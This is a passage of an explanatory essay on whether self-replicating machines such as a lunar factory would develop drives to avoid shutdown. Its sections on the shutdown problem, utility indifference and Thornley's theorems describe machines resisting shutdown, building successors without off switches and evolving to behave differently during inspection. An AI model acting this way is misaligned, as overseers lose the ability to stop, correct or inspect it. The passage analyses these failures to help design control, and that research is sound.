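Thorstad also points out that an agent maximises its own rewards, not the reassigned ones, so the reassignments matter only if training could easily have given it one of those other goals. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Mistakes in training also needn't be random. For example, the imagined mining robot that learned to climb instead of looking for its charging station ended up with a goal closely related to the intended one.

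Gallow also starts from random goals, but gets weaker results. He imagines an ideally rational agent called Sia with randomly selected desires, and asks whether she is more likely to choose some acts than if she chose at random. He finds that she tends to leave less to chance, preserve her desires and keep more choices available for later, but he finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. Copying itself might help a robot leave less to chance, since success would depend less on one machine, and keep more choices available, since a spare robot allows more plans. But the copy might malfunction, which would leave more to chance.

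*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the tendency to preserve desires. It argues that an agent isn't irrational to abandon a goal, because it then no longer has the goal it is failing to pursue. This would help people who want to change a machine's goals. However, a machine that anticipates the change can still work out that its present goal will be less likely to be achieved.

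Both Gallow's model and the theorems assume that the value of one outcome is unrelated to the value of similar ones. Real goals have more structure. A robot that values clean panels values many situations in which the panels are clean, and the robot may still be functioning in most of them. When a reader argued that most random goals would favour gaining control early and using it later, Gallow replied that he wasn't at all confident what would happen in such a case.

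In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals. But he thinks the idea may not predict much, because we often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. For example, a bigger ore store and a bigger solar roof would each make a factory more powerful for some purposes. He thinks the idea is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining almost total power.

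Heylighen makes a different objection, based on the limits of computation. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, far too many for any computer to examine. The real world has many more possibilities, so no machine could find and remove every obstacle to its goal. Heylighen concludes that an intelligent system needs learned judgments about which steps are sensible, and that language models absorb these from human writing, along with human values. As a small example, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds.

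A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do. Heylighen's objection about limited computing power applies mainly to extreme plans. A robot sent to fetch coffee can notice its own off switch without listing every possible obstacle, just as chess programs beat the best human players without examining every possible game. Chess programs that train by playing against themselves also learn to protect the queen, although the rules reward only checkmate. Limited computing power therefore doesn't prevent instrumental drives.

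Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He notes that most people want money but few would rob a bank to get it, because they care about other things too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying all their rivals.

This is less reassuring about self-replicating machines, which can compete with people on a much smaller scale. The cleaning robot would compete with the crew just by using up their spare parts. It might hold back if it also valued the crew's safety, but its designer would have to give it that value.

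### Which machines each argument covers

The two sides often have different machines in mind. A machine with fixed responses doesn't plan, so it can't work out that staying on or copying itself would be useful, and the separation argument fully applies to it. The two lower layers of von Tiesenhausen's factory are of this kind. They could have a badly chosen threshold or acquire a bad trigger through imprinting, but they couldn't develop a new drive by reasoning.

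A planner with a narrow scope compares actions from a fixed list, using a model that covers only part of the world. A chess program protects its queen but not its power cable, because its model includes only the board. A narrow planner can develop instrumental drives, but only towards things in its model. A program that schedules work in the lunar factory might learn to hoard electricity. If its list of actions includes building a copy, it might build too many. But it couldn't plan to stop people from switching it off if its model included neither the people nor the switch. Its designer therefore has a good idea of which harmful drives to check for.

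A planner with an open scope can model itself and the people in charge, and it can find actions that nobody listed. Omohundro and Russell are concerned with this kind of machine. The fourth step of the separation argument fails for it, because it can acquire drives that nobody gave it. The critics are right that these drives need not be strong or universal. Their strength depends on the machine's goal, what else it values, and what it would lose by protecting or copying itself. A designer would have to work out the strength of these drives for each goal, as in the coffee example, which would be difficult if training had produced the goal.

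Keeping the planner narrow is safer, but harder in a machine that replicates. The machine may have to improvise on an unfamiliar site with nobody nearby. It also needs a detailed description of its own body to repair and copy itself, and that description would normally include the off switch.

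## Keeping a drive below human goals in a machine that can rebuild itself

A factory that repairs and copies itself has to work on all of its own parts, including the receiver that lets people turn it off. A designer who wants its drives to give way to human goals therefore has to build that priority into a machine that could remove it. The designer also has to decide exactly what "giving way" means.

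### Three versions of subordination

Suppose the factory scores each of its options in two ways. D measures how well the option satisfies its drive to replicate, and H measures how well it fits what the responsible humans want. There are at least three ways to put H above D:

- *Strict ranking:* the factory picks the option with the highest H and uses D only to break ties.
- *Weighted trade-off:* it picks the option with the highest D + wH, where w is a number the designer chooses.
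- *Deference:* it pursues D until people correct it, then does what they ask. It does nothing beforehand to make the correction more or less likely.

These versions come apart if controllers on Earth order the factory to stop when it has half finished a replica.

The best-known strict ranking is the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. A robot must not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two. If the drive to replicate ranks no higher than self-protection, the factory obeys an order to stop. But if it calculates that the half-built roof could fall on a visiting crew, the law against harm outranks the order, and the factory has to keep building until the roof is safe, even if the controllers know that the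 crew has already left. The laws also apply only to orders that people have given, so they don't directly forbid the factory from making people less likely to give one.

Strict ranking can also leave the lower drive with almost no influence. If H is the chance that nobody gets hurt, an improvement of one in a billion outranks building an entire replica, so the factory might keep inspecting its roof and never build one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) nonetheless argues for scales of this general kind. "Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of one good can make up for a loss of another. The paper treats the shutdown instruction as a separate variable, equal to 1 or 0, and requires that the machine's preferences about its work not depend on its preferences about that variable.

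The result of a weighted trade-off depends on the numbers. If a replica is worth 100 points and the penalty for disobeying an order to stop is 1,000, the factory stops. But the replica would also make replicas. If it is the first in a twenty-year programme of yearly doubling, it and its descendants will make up 524,288 of the final 1,048,576 factories. A factory whose score counts all of them would lose more than 52 million points by stopping, so it would carry on despite the penalty. A fixed penalty is therefore less reliable with an open-ended drive to replicate than with a set point.

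Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues define deference more fully in *Corrigibility* (2015). A corrigible system tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It also preserves people's ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds new systems, so it creates a successor only if the successor is corrigible too. A self-replicating machine needs this last property every time it copies itself, while ordinary machines rarely need it.

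A deferential factory stops because its controllers ask it to, whether or not it calculates that they are right, but somebody still has to define "stop". Soares and colleagues consider a machine that is putting up a building when the order arrives. If its heavy equipment halts at once, people nearby could be in danger. If it takes the building down first, parts of the machine have to keep running for hours or days. The lunar factory might have a furnace full of molten rock and a roof panel hanging from a crane. A sensible rule might let it lower the panel and cool the furnace but start nothing new. A looser rule, such as "make the site safe", could keep it working for years.

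### What NASA's team made of the Three Laws

NASA's 1980 study team called the Three Laws an excellent prescription of what is required, but not of how to accomplish it. The team thought a robot would need common sense, intelligence and consciousness to follow the laws, and nobody knew how to build those in. The team imagined a literal-minded bulldozer driver who, told to drive into the parking lot, does so even if it is full of cars. It isn't clear why a robot would have to be conscious to obey an order, but it would certainly need some common sense to recognise harm.

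The team also worried that a self-replicating machine could get around its rules of behaviour, because a machine that reproduces in unfamiliar surroundings would probably need some ability to reprogram itself. Putting the rules in permanent hardware might not prevent this, since a machine that understands its components well enough to repair them might also be able to rewire them. The team doubted that spreading the rules through the whole machine would solve the problem. Von Tiesenhausen's barrier between his factory's reasoning layer and its reflexes has the same weakness.

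The team concluded that it would be nearly impossible to guarantee the good behaviour of an intelligent, conscious replicator, just as it is with people. It expected, without giving evidence, that people could teach such machines right and wrong, and that the machines would probably keep to a moral standard more faithfully than humans do. It also worried that a machine could rewire itself, but a machine that could change its rules might have no reason to.

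### Copying without a description

Another idea is to leave the rule out of the machine's stored description of itself, so that the machine would find no record of it when consulting the description to plan a repair. NASA's team thought this would probably fail too, because of work by Richard Laing, who studied the logic of self-reproducing machines in the 1970s.

In von Neumann's scheme, a machine builds its copy from a stored description. Laing showed that a machine can start without one. It has a built-in routine for making a small analyser, which moves over the machine and reports the type and position of each component. The machine then builds a duplicate from this report. Because the analyser examines the machine one piece at a time, it avoids the old objection that a part can't comprehend the whole. A machine that can inspect itself this way can also discover a component that its designer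 left out of the description.

Laing's designs are logical models in which the machine can recognise every kind of component it contains. A real factory might recognise a motor or a beam but not be able to read a microchip's contents. NASA's team preferred von Neumann's scheme for an actual factory because the alternatives were mostly more complicated. So Laing's result shows that leaving a rule out doesn't guarantee the machine will never find it, but it doesn't establish that a particular factory would.

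Leaving the rule out of the description has a more immediate drawback in von Neumann's scheme. The constructor builds only what the description contains, so the copies wouldn't have the rule unless something else added it. A machine that copies itself by inspecting its own body avoids this problem, because the copy gets whatever is in the parent's body. But that includes any damage or alterations the parent has picked up during its life.

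The two methods can also check each other. The team noted that a machine could compare its stored description with the results of an inspection, then repair or reject a machine that didn't match. If the description includes the stopping rule, this check could reveal a copy that has lost it. A designer may therefore gain more by recording the rule openly than by hiding it.

### The unplugging problem

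NASA's team then asked whether people could always shut the machine off. It first treated this as a question of logic, asking whether a designer can build in a mechanism that lets an outsider interrupt the machine but that the machine can't get around by reprogramming or rebuilding itself. The team later asked how sophisticated a machine would have to be, at minimum, to discover and evade such a mechanism.

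It reached no firm conclusion, but thought the machine would need at least four capabilities:

1. forming new concepts
2. inspecting itself
3. writing its own programs
4. reconfiguring its own body or instruments.

The team thought a machine that lacked any one of these four probably couldn't work out how to prevent its own deactivation. They didn't know whether a machine with all four could, and called this an urgent subject for research.

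A designer could leave out some of the abilities on the list, but this is harder in a self-replicating machine, which needs to reconfigure equipment to build a copy and may need to inspect itself to make repairs. Concept formation and programming are easier to omit, and the lower layers of von Tiesenhausen's factory do without them, but Xie's Dalek already writes new programs for itself.

A machine can also become hard to shut down without any of these capabilities. The team asked whether people could turn off all their computers, or the US Social Security Administration, and answered that giving up a widely used technology is difficult and often unwise. If a city came to depend on power from replicating factories, shutting them down might do too much harm to be an option, even if their off switches worked perfectly.

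### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues look for a score that gives a machine no reason to interfere with its off switch. They don't think penalties for deception or for blocking the switch are enough, because a machine with a reason to mislead people would look for ways to do so that didn't meet the designer's definition of deception. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

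In the model, the machine acts, people press the shutdown button or don't, and the machine acts again. One score, U_N, measures its normal work, and another, U_S, rewards it for shutting down properly. The simplest way to combine them is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for stopping if somebody does.

Suppose a factory expects 100 points from its normal work, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the controllers will press the button. If stopping is worth 40 points, its expected score is

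0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88

If the machine could spend 5 points' worth of work to make sure nobody pressed the shutdown button, it would score 95, so it has a reason to interfere. If stopping is worth 150 points, its expected score is 110, but it could get 150 by making sure somebody presses the button. Soares and colleagues warn that such a machine might deliberately do harm so that people would shut it down.

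A reward of 100 would remove both incentives, but only while the factory's prospects stayed the same. If it found a rich seam of ore that raised the value of its normal work to 300, it would again do better by avoiding shutdown.

Utility indifference, a method that Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had developed, adjusts the reward as prospects change:

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

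U = U_S + f(a), if somebody does

Here a is the machine's first action, and f is a compensation:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

E means the expected value, and the bar means "given". The first term adds the reward the machine would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts the reward it expects from shutting down.

Suppose U_S gives 10 points for stopping properly and none for carrying on. If the factory's normal work is worth 100, the compensation is 100 − 10 = 90. Once somebody presses the button, the factory scores 10 + 90 = 100 by stopping and 0 + 90 = 90 by carrying on, so it stops. Before then, its expected score is 100 whether or not anybody presses the button. Spending 5 points on interference would lower its score to 95 in both cases. If the factory finds the rich seam, the compensation rises to 290 and the factory remains indifferent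 to whether the button is pressed.

The method makes the machine plan as if nobody will ever press the button, which can lead it to arrange for the button to be pressed. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected score is 5. But suppose it first builds an arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the compensation makes the score with a press 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. A factory scored the same way might arrange to have itself shut down whenever a mine turned out to be poor.

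### Successors without a switch

Utility indifference also gives a machine no reason to put a working off switch in its successors. Suppose the factory is designing a copy, and adding a shutdown receiver would take extra work worth 1 point. A copy without one will keep digging after the controllers have ordered everything to stop, which U_S scores at −1,000.

| Design of the copy | U_N, if nobody presses | U_S, if somebody presses | Compensation, f | Total if somebody presses |
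|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| With a receiver | 99 | 10 | 89 | 99 |
| Without a receiver | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The factory does better by leaving the receiver out of its copy, whether or not anybody presses the button. If somebody does press it, the original factory still stops but the copy doesn't. The factory loses 1,000 points for the copy's disobedience, but the compensation restores them. Soares and colleagues prove that the machine makes the same choice however small the saving and however bad the consequences.

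Despite this result, the factory might keep a receiver that is already in the stored description it copies, because editing the description could take more work than building the part. But if receivers ran short, it would build copies without them rather than wait for more, and a factory that designed new kinds of successor would have no reason to use any work or materials on them.

*Utility indifference*, a page on the online reference site Arbital, includes in the original problem the requirement that the AI want to preserve the switch and what it does, even when it can modify itself. It is hard to decide how much effort the machine should put into this. If it has to put preserving the switch above everything else, it might use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down, much like the factory that keeps counting its 20 copies. Soares and colleagues don't know how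 much effort would be reasonable. They report that Armstrong's own version of the method avoids the problem with successors, but that the resulting machine acts as if it had false beliefs and may take bad gambles.

### Thornley's three theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks whether the difficulty is specific to these scores or more general. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about agents with a shutdown button. The theorems cover a wider range of agents than the earlier results, including some that don't maximise an expected score.

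The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. Under certain conditions, the agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers to keep running and try to cause one if it prefers to shut down. These conditions include that the agent has consistent preferences, can think one step ahead, and cares about interfering with the button only because of the results.

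This theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about shutdown, but the second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have one. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. If it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with four, it must prefer a long life with five facts to the short life with three, and the short life with three to a long life with three. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life, so it must have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one.

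According to the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence the shutdown button. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now. It would then give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101.

A designer could make the agent discount future rewards more steeply, but this is a poor solution for a self-replicating machine. Building a copy uses time and materials now in return for more output later, so a discount steep enough to stop the machine from protecting its future might also stop it from replicating.

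Another option is to train the agent to dislike interfering with its button. Thornley doubts this would be reliable. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference it met in training, which might not include building a successor that ignores the button. Or the aversion might be strong enough in training but too weak when the agent had much more to gain.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the first theorem leaves out the effect of asking a machine to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a machine might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that something is wrong, so a machine that cares about the consequences might then prefer to stop. And if it cares about human wishes, it won't be indifferent to whether it obeys.

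This is a good reason not to treat the theorem as a prediction about all machines. But Thorstad assumes that the designer has already made the machine care about human wishes or the harm it might do, and mainly discusses shutdown when the alternative is an existential catastrophe. An order to leave some ore for a neighbouring base would be a much weaker warning to the factory.

### Preferences with gaps

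The second and third theorems assume that, given any two outcomes, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents that don't satisfy this condition. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is the full course of an agent's actions and their results.

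A POST factory would prefer five copies to four if it was going to run for ten years in either case, but it would have no preference between stopping after three years with four copies and stopping after ten with nine. This gap in its preferences would remain if the longer run produced a tenth copy, whereas a factory that was indifferent between the original two outcomes would then prefer the longer run. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, an agent with such gaps in effect ignores how likely each length is and tries to do well whatever the length turns out to be. It would therefore have no reason to give up anything to run longer.

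There is some early experimental support. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simulated agents to collect coins on a grid. The agents could make a game longer by moving onto a button. The researchers measured neutrality about length as

−Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible length. With two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, while one that chooses the longer game 90 per cent of the time scores about 0.47. The trained agents came close to the best possible score for neutrality, and also collected nearly as many coins as they could for each length.

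Thorstad objects that this neutrality can greatly reduce what an agent gains. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100, an ordinary agent chooses the long game, while a neutral one chooses each half the time and averages 50.5 coins. The loss could be serious for a replicator, since most of its output comes after the last few doublings. But it arises only when the machine can choose how long it runs. If only the controllers can end the run, the machine can stay neutral without cutting the run short.

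Self-repair needs more care in the design. If a broken bearing ends a trajectory in the same way as an order to stop, a POST factory has no reason to replace the bearing just to keep running. The designer would have to make the factory treat a breakdown differently from an ordered shutdown, so that it maintains itself without resisting its controllers.

POST doesn't by itself solve the problem of successors either. Thornley notes that willingness to shut down is narrower than corrigibility, which also includes repairing the shutdown button and keeping new agents under control. In the earlier example, leaving out the receiver saves a point however long the parent runs. A POST factory that had preferences only about its own output would therefore leave it out, as an indifferent one would.

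Defenders of POST expect attempts to build disobedient successors to be easy to notice. A POST agent won't give up anything to hide them in order to avoid shutdown, and an agent that trained a new AI would have trouble making it do what the agent wanted. Both points are weaker for a self-replicating factory. Building new machines is its normal work, so another one wouldn't look suspicious. It also doesn't have to train a successor from scratch, since it can copy most of its own program and change one part.

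POST has an advantage over utility indifference here because it restricts the factory's preferences only between runs of different lengths. A designer could add a preference for copies with working receivers when the lengths are the same, and no compensation would cancel the penalty for leaving a receiver out. But that preference would have to be strong enough to outweigh whatever the factory saves by omitting receivers, and broad enough to cover successors nobody had thought of. Thornley's doubts about training an agent not to interfere with its own button apply here too.

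## How selection among copies changes what machines pursue

Even a factory that always puts human goals first can build a faulty copy that doesn't. If the fault doesn't change how fast the copy reproduces, faulty machines stay rare, as in the earlier example, where they made up about a hundred in a million. But if faulty machines leave more copies than the others, their share grows with every generation until most of the machines pursue something their designer never intended. This can happen without anyone programming the new drive or any machine reasoning its way to it.

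### What evolution requires

Freitas and Merkle list three conditions for evolution by natural selection. The machines must multiply, their copies must resemble them (heredity), and the copies must sometimes differ from them (variation). Some of the differences must also affect how many copies a machine makes. Perfect copies have no variation, so even if a factory on poor soil made fewer copies than one on rich soil, the next generation would still pursue exactly what the last one did.

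Accurate copying of the stored description doesn't guarantee perfect copies. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning that a badly built robot arm might tend to build other arms with the same flaw, even though the blueprint hasn't changed. They also quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who compares such flaws to prion disorders, in which a misfolded protein spreads its shape without any change in DNA. In the lunar factory, a slightly short gauge could lead to short gauges in every later factory.

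Some variation would be deliberate. NASA's team expected that factories on different sites would need different mixtures of machines and that their main program would grow from one generation to the next.

The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, shows how the average of any trait changes over one generation. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version that can be written as

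change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + E_sel[z′ − z]

Here z is a machine's value for the trait, f is its fitness (the number of copies it leaves), and f̄ is the average fitness. The first term is the effect of selection. Its covariance, Cov, is positive if machines with more of the trait tend to leave more copies and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The second term is the effect of imperfect copying. In it, z′ is the average value among a machine's copies, and E_sel is an average over parents, weighted by the number of copies each leaves.

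For example, let z be 1 for a useful factory, meaning one that does the work people want from it, and 0 for one that does not. Suppose 90 per cent of factories are useful and leave one copy each, while the others leave an average of 1.1. Average fitness is then 1.01, and the selection term is 0.9/1.01 − 0.9, or about −0.009. If one in a thousand copies of a useful factory does not do this work, the copying term is about −0.001. Together, the two terms reduce the share of useful factories from 90 to about 89 per cent in one generation.

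A designer can tell from the sign of the first term which drives are at risk. A factory that neglects its solar roof soon has no power to build copies, so selection preserves the drives to maintain its power supply and repair itself. But a factory leaves fewer copies if it gives its products away, saves ore for a neighbouring base or stops when told to. Selection therefore tends to preserve the drives a machine needs for copying and weaken those its designer added for other people's benefit.

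### How fast neglect spreads

Suppose a field is full at a million factories, so that each new one replaces one that has worn out, and a single factory has a heritable fault that makes it neglect its duties. Let w be the number of copies a neglectful factory leaves for each copy a dutiful one leaves. The ratio of neglectful to dutiful factories starts at about one to a million and grows by a factor of w each generation. The two kinds are equally common after

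n = ln(1,000,000) / ln(w)

generations. If neglectful factories copy themselves 10 per cent faster, this takes about 145 generations. If they copy themselves twice as fast, it takes about 20.

The more work people ask of the factories, the more a variant gains by neglecting it. A factory that gives people 9 of every 100 tons it produces could copy itself about 10 per cent faster by keeping those 9 tons. One that gives people half its output could copy itself twice as fast by keeping everything.

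With the smaller advantage, little seems to change for a long time. At generation 72, roughly one factory in a thousand is neglectful, and inspectors who checked a hundred at random would have a 9 per cent chance of finding one. The share is still only 1.4 per cent at generation 100, but it reaches half at generation 145. After another 145 generations, only about one factory in a million still does its duties.

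These figures ignore luck, but a lone variant might break down before it copies itself. If the number of copies varies randomly around its average (following a Poisson distribution), a variant with a 10 per cent advantage has a line of descendants that eventually dies out about 82 per cent of the time. Still, at the earlier error rate of one copying in 100,000, a million factories produce about ten new neglectful factories every generation, and one of their lines would soon become established.

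The number of generations makes a bigger difference. The same ratio applies while a population is growing, so a variant with a 10 per cent advantage would increase its share less than sevenfold over the lunar factory's 20 doublings. A variant that copied itself twice as fast would have caught up with the rest by then, unless the designer had capped the number of generations at a lower figure.

### From neglect to deceit

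NASA's team took this argument much further, and thought that evolutionary explanations of social behaviour might fit machines better than people. Biologists can't easily answer critics who ask where selfishness or distrust of strangers is located in human genes, but a machine's behaviour comes from a program that it can pass on to its copies.

The team predicted that a machine that concentrated on reproducing and neglected its other tasks might soon have descendants throughout the population. It also predicted that machines would come to prefer their own kind. Designers might build this preference in, since a factory has to distinguish the machines it should repair and supply from the foreign or defective ones it should dismantle. But the team pointed out that the preference could also arise by chance. If one machine happened to help others like itself and to ignore or dismantle the rest,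 its type would leave more copies.

The team then considered what would follow if a machine's treatment depended on its kinship. Submitting to a close inspection would become risky, because it would show whether a machine was friend or foe. Machines would come to rely on signals in each other's behaviour instead. An unrelated machine that gave the signal could get free repairs, materials and energy, or come close enough to dismantle the machine it had fooled. It could use what it saved to make copies, which would inherit the false signal. Machines that happened to have a way of detecting the cheats would then do better than those that kept supplying them.

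Finally, the team thought unrelated machines might come to help one another in return for later help if they live a long time, stay in contact and sometimes depend on each other. The machines would also need to remember who had helped them, and to weigh what they would give up by helping against the chance of being helped in return.

Only the first prediction follows almost directly from selection. It requires that some machines inherit the neglect and that duties use up time or materials that could go into copies, as they do in any factory that makes products for people. Kin preference also requires that machines can recognise their own type and that their help adds more copies than it prevents. A repair that reduces the helper's output by a tenth of a copy still increases the type's numbers if it saves a machine that will build two more. But in a field where nearly all the machines are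 alike, a preference for kin changes little until a different type appears.

The predictions about deceit depend on how the machines identify each other. A machine gains nothing from a false signal if it must pass a structural inspection before it receives help, and a designer could require this. Detecting cheats also has to take fewer resources than the cheating does. The prediction that machines will return favours needs the most assumptions, and the team called it only a possibility. But even the early steps could harm people. A machine that dismantles whatever is unlike itself might dismantle a crew's rover, or an improved model sent from Earth to replace it.

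In an appendix to the study, W. E. Bradley describes another way to cheat. He imagines a self-copying workshop run by mobile robots. A robot with a faulty program could enter the workshop and use its tools to build only more robots like itself, much as a virus uses a cell. The robot could spread without carrying copying equipment, as long as it could reach a workshop.

### Selection among computer programs

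Something similar to Bradley's robot has appeared in software. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tom Ray started Tierra, the simulated computer mentioned earlier, with a self-copying program he had written by hand. He gave it no goals, but its descendants included "parasites" that fed off other self-copying programs.

Avida, a later system, also starts from a handwritten ancestor, but it gives extra running time to programs that carry out certain calculations. Programs that don't do the calculations therefore copy themselves more slowly. The experimenters have made the covariance between useful work and fitness in the Price equation positive. The designer of a self-replicating factory could try the same thing by supplying scarce parts only in exchange for products.

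Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether self-copying programs could arise without a self-copying ancestor. They filled 131,072 programs with 64 random bytes each, in a language where only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program and split it again. A program could overwrite itself or its partner, but nothing rewarded it for doing so. Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs.

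The takeovers were about as frequent when the researchers turned off random mutation. When they stopped 1,000 runs after 128 rounds, only three had produced a takeover, so the starting programs rarely included a replicator that could spread. They concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

Knierim, Versari and colleagues revised that conclusion in *BFF* (2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the original study. The earlier work could detect replicators only once they had taken over. Knierim and colleagues built a test for individual replicators and found that the first one appeared, on average, after the system had produced about 5 million programs. Generating completely random programs took 29 million, but random generation took only 450,000 if half the bytes were instructions. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially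 good way to find replicators, but replicators can't take over without it.

In either account, the first replicator is a piece of code that happens to copy itself, without any prior drive to do so, and it becomes common because copying makes more of it. The chance of one arising depends heavily on how short a replicator can be. In a language called SUBLEQ, the shortest one Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose from random code in billions of executions. In a variant of the language, 25 bytes were enough, but again none arose. When the researchers added a handwritten replicator, it often took over. A lunar factory is vastly more complicated than a 60-byte program, so nobody should expect ordinary mining equipment to start replicating by accident. The danger comes from what happens to a replicator after somebody has built it.

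In the experiments, how fast a replicator spread also depended on which programs could meet. When any two could meet, a replicator typically took over half the population in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the population size. On a square grid where programs met only near neighbours, the number was proportional to the length of a side. Factories that can build only on adjacent ground are more like the grid, so neglect would probably take more than the 145 generations calculated above to spread through a large field.

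### When replicators have work to do

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) report the closest experimental test of the neglect prediction in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They began with 524,288 random 32-byte programs, divided into 32 groups, and assigned each group a formula to calculate. A program that gave the right answer for three random inputs could raise its chance of interacting with another program from 30 per cent to as much as 100 per cent. The system never copied programs itself, so to spread, a program needed its own copying code, which had to fit in the same 32 bytes as any code for the calculation.

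The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, they displaced programs that could do the calculations, and the number of formulas solved fell. Doing the calculations more than tripled a program's chance of interacting, but this didn't help programs that couldn't copy themselves. Later, a replicator appeared that needed only a few bytes to copy itself, which left room for other code. The number of formulas solved then recovered and kept rising. A reward for useful work can therefore succeed, but only among machines that can both copy themselves and do the work.

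The compact replicator also took over in runs without any tasks, though more slowly. Cicala and colleagues attribute this to its tolerance of errors, because it was more likely to keep copying correctly after random changes to its bytes. Harris discusses the same effect in biology under the name "survival of the flattest". Suppose one type of machine builds two copies per generation but only 60 per cent work, while another builds 1.5, of which 90 per cent work. The first leaves 1.2 working copies and the second 1.35, so the slower builder eventually outnumbers the faster one.

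Selection favours machines that keep reproducing after an error, including an error that deletes the rule that makes them stop. A designer who wants errors to be fatal so that they can't spread would therefore need a separate way to check copies for mistakes.

Cicala and colleagues also made programs that took longer on the test less likely to interact. Many programs evolved to halt as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, they evolved to do this only during the test. The emulator stored the test input, a number from 0 to 15, in a place that always held zero when two programs interacted. These programs halted early if the number there wasn't zero, and otherwise continued and copied themselves.

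These programs show that selection among random changes can produce machines that behave differently under test, even if the machines can't reason about the test. The programs weren't hiding anything, since they still had to give correct answers. But if inspectors rejected factories that copied themselves too fast, and the inspection site differed detectably from the real one, the same process could produce factories that copied slowly only during inspection.

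In a control experiment, the researchers had the system copy the programs, so they didn't need copying code. These programs solved more of the harder formulas than the self-copying programs did. Having an outside system copy the machines may therefore improve their performance, at least when space for instructions is limited, as well as make them easier to control.

### Machines that design their successors

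Random errors produced most of the new variants in these experiments. A machine that can redesign itself could change far more in one generation. Harris's model represents every possible program as a point on a tree. A branch leads to each successor the program might design, and each branch has a probability. A terabyte of memory could hold any one of about 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion different programs, so Harris assumes that a line of designs never returns to an earlier one.

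In this model, people can't control which successor a program designs, but they decide how much computing power the program gets, which determines its fitness. They might base this decision on an objective measure, such as performance on a task, or on their own judgment of how useful the program is.

Selection among copies doesn't always raise average fitness. Without copying errors, a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher guarantees that average fitness never falls. In each generation, it grows by the variance in fitness divided by the average, which is never negative. But the theorem doesn't cover machines that design something new each time. Harris's simplest counterexample is a tree with only one branch at each point, where every program designs a slightly worse one. Fitness can then fall towards zero because selection has no alternatives to choose from.

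Long-term success in the model depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent:

g = limit of (f̄₀ × f̄₁ × … × f̄ₛ₋₁)^(1/s) as s grows

Here f̄₀ is the fitness of the original design, f̄₁ is the average fitness of its immediate successors, and so on for s generations. The exponent is the average factor by which the line multiplies each generation.

Suppose people give design A enough resources for three successors and design B enough for two. If A's descendants then leave only one successor each while B's always leave two, A has three descendants after ten generations and B has 1,024. Their lineage exponents are 1 and 2. If one line has a lower exponent than another, its share of the population eventually shrinks to nothing, however well it did at first. To predict how a self-designing factory would turn out, people would have to examine the machines it designs as well as the factory itself.

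Harris then adds a condition called η-locking. Every design must have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and makes only further copies of itself. Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, nearly the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness that any line can reach. Locked copies preserve a good design even when its other successors turn out worse, and the best locked lines gradually outgrow the rest.

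A weaker condition is that each design has at least a chance η of producing a successor as fit as itself. This guarantees only that long-run growth is at least η times the highest reachable fitness. If η is 0.1 and the highest fitness is 10, the line's average growth factor can't stay below 1 in the long run, but average fitness can keep fluctuating. If fitness has no upper limit, a large part of each generation may be useless even with locking.

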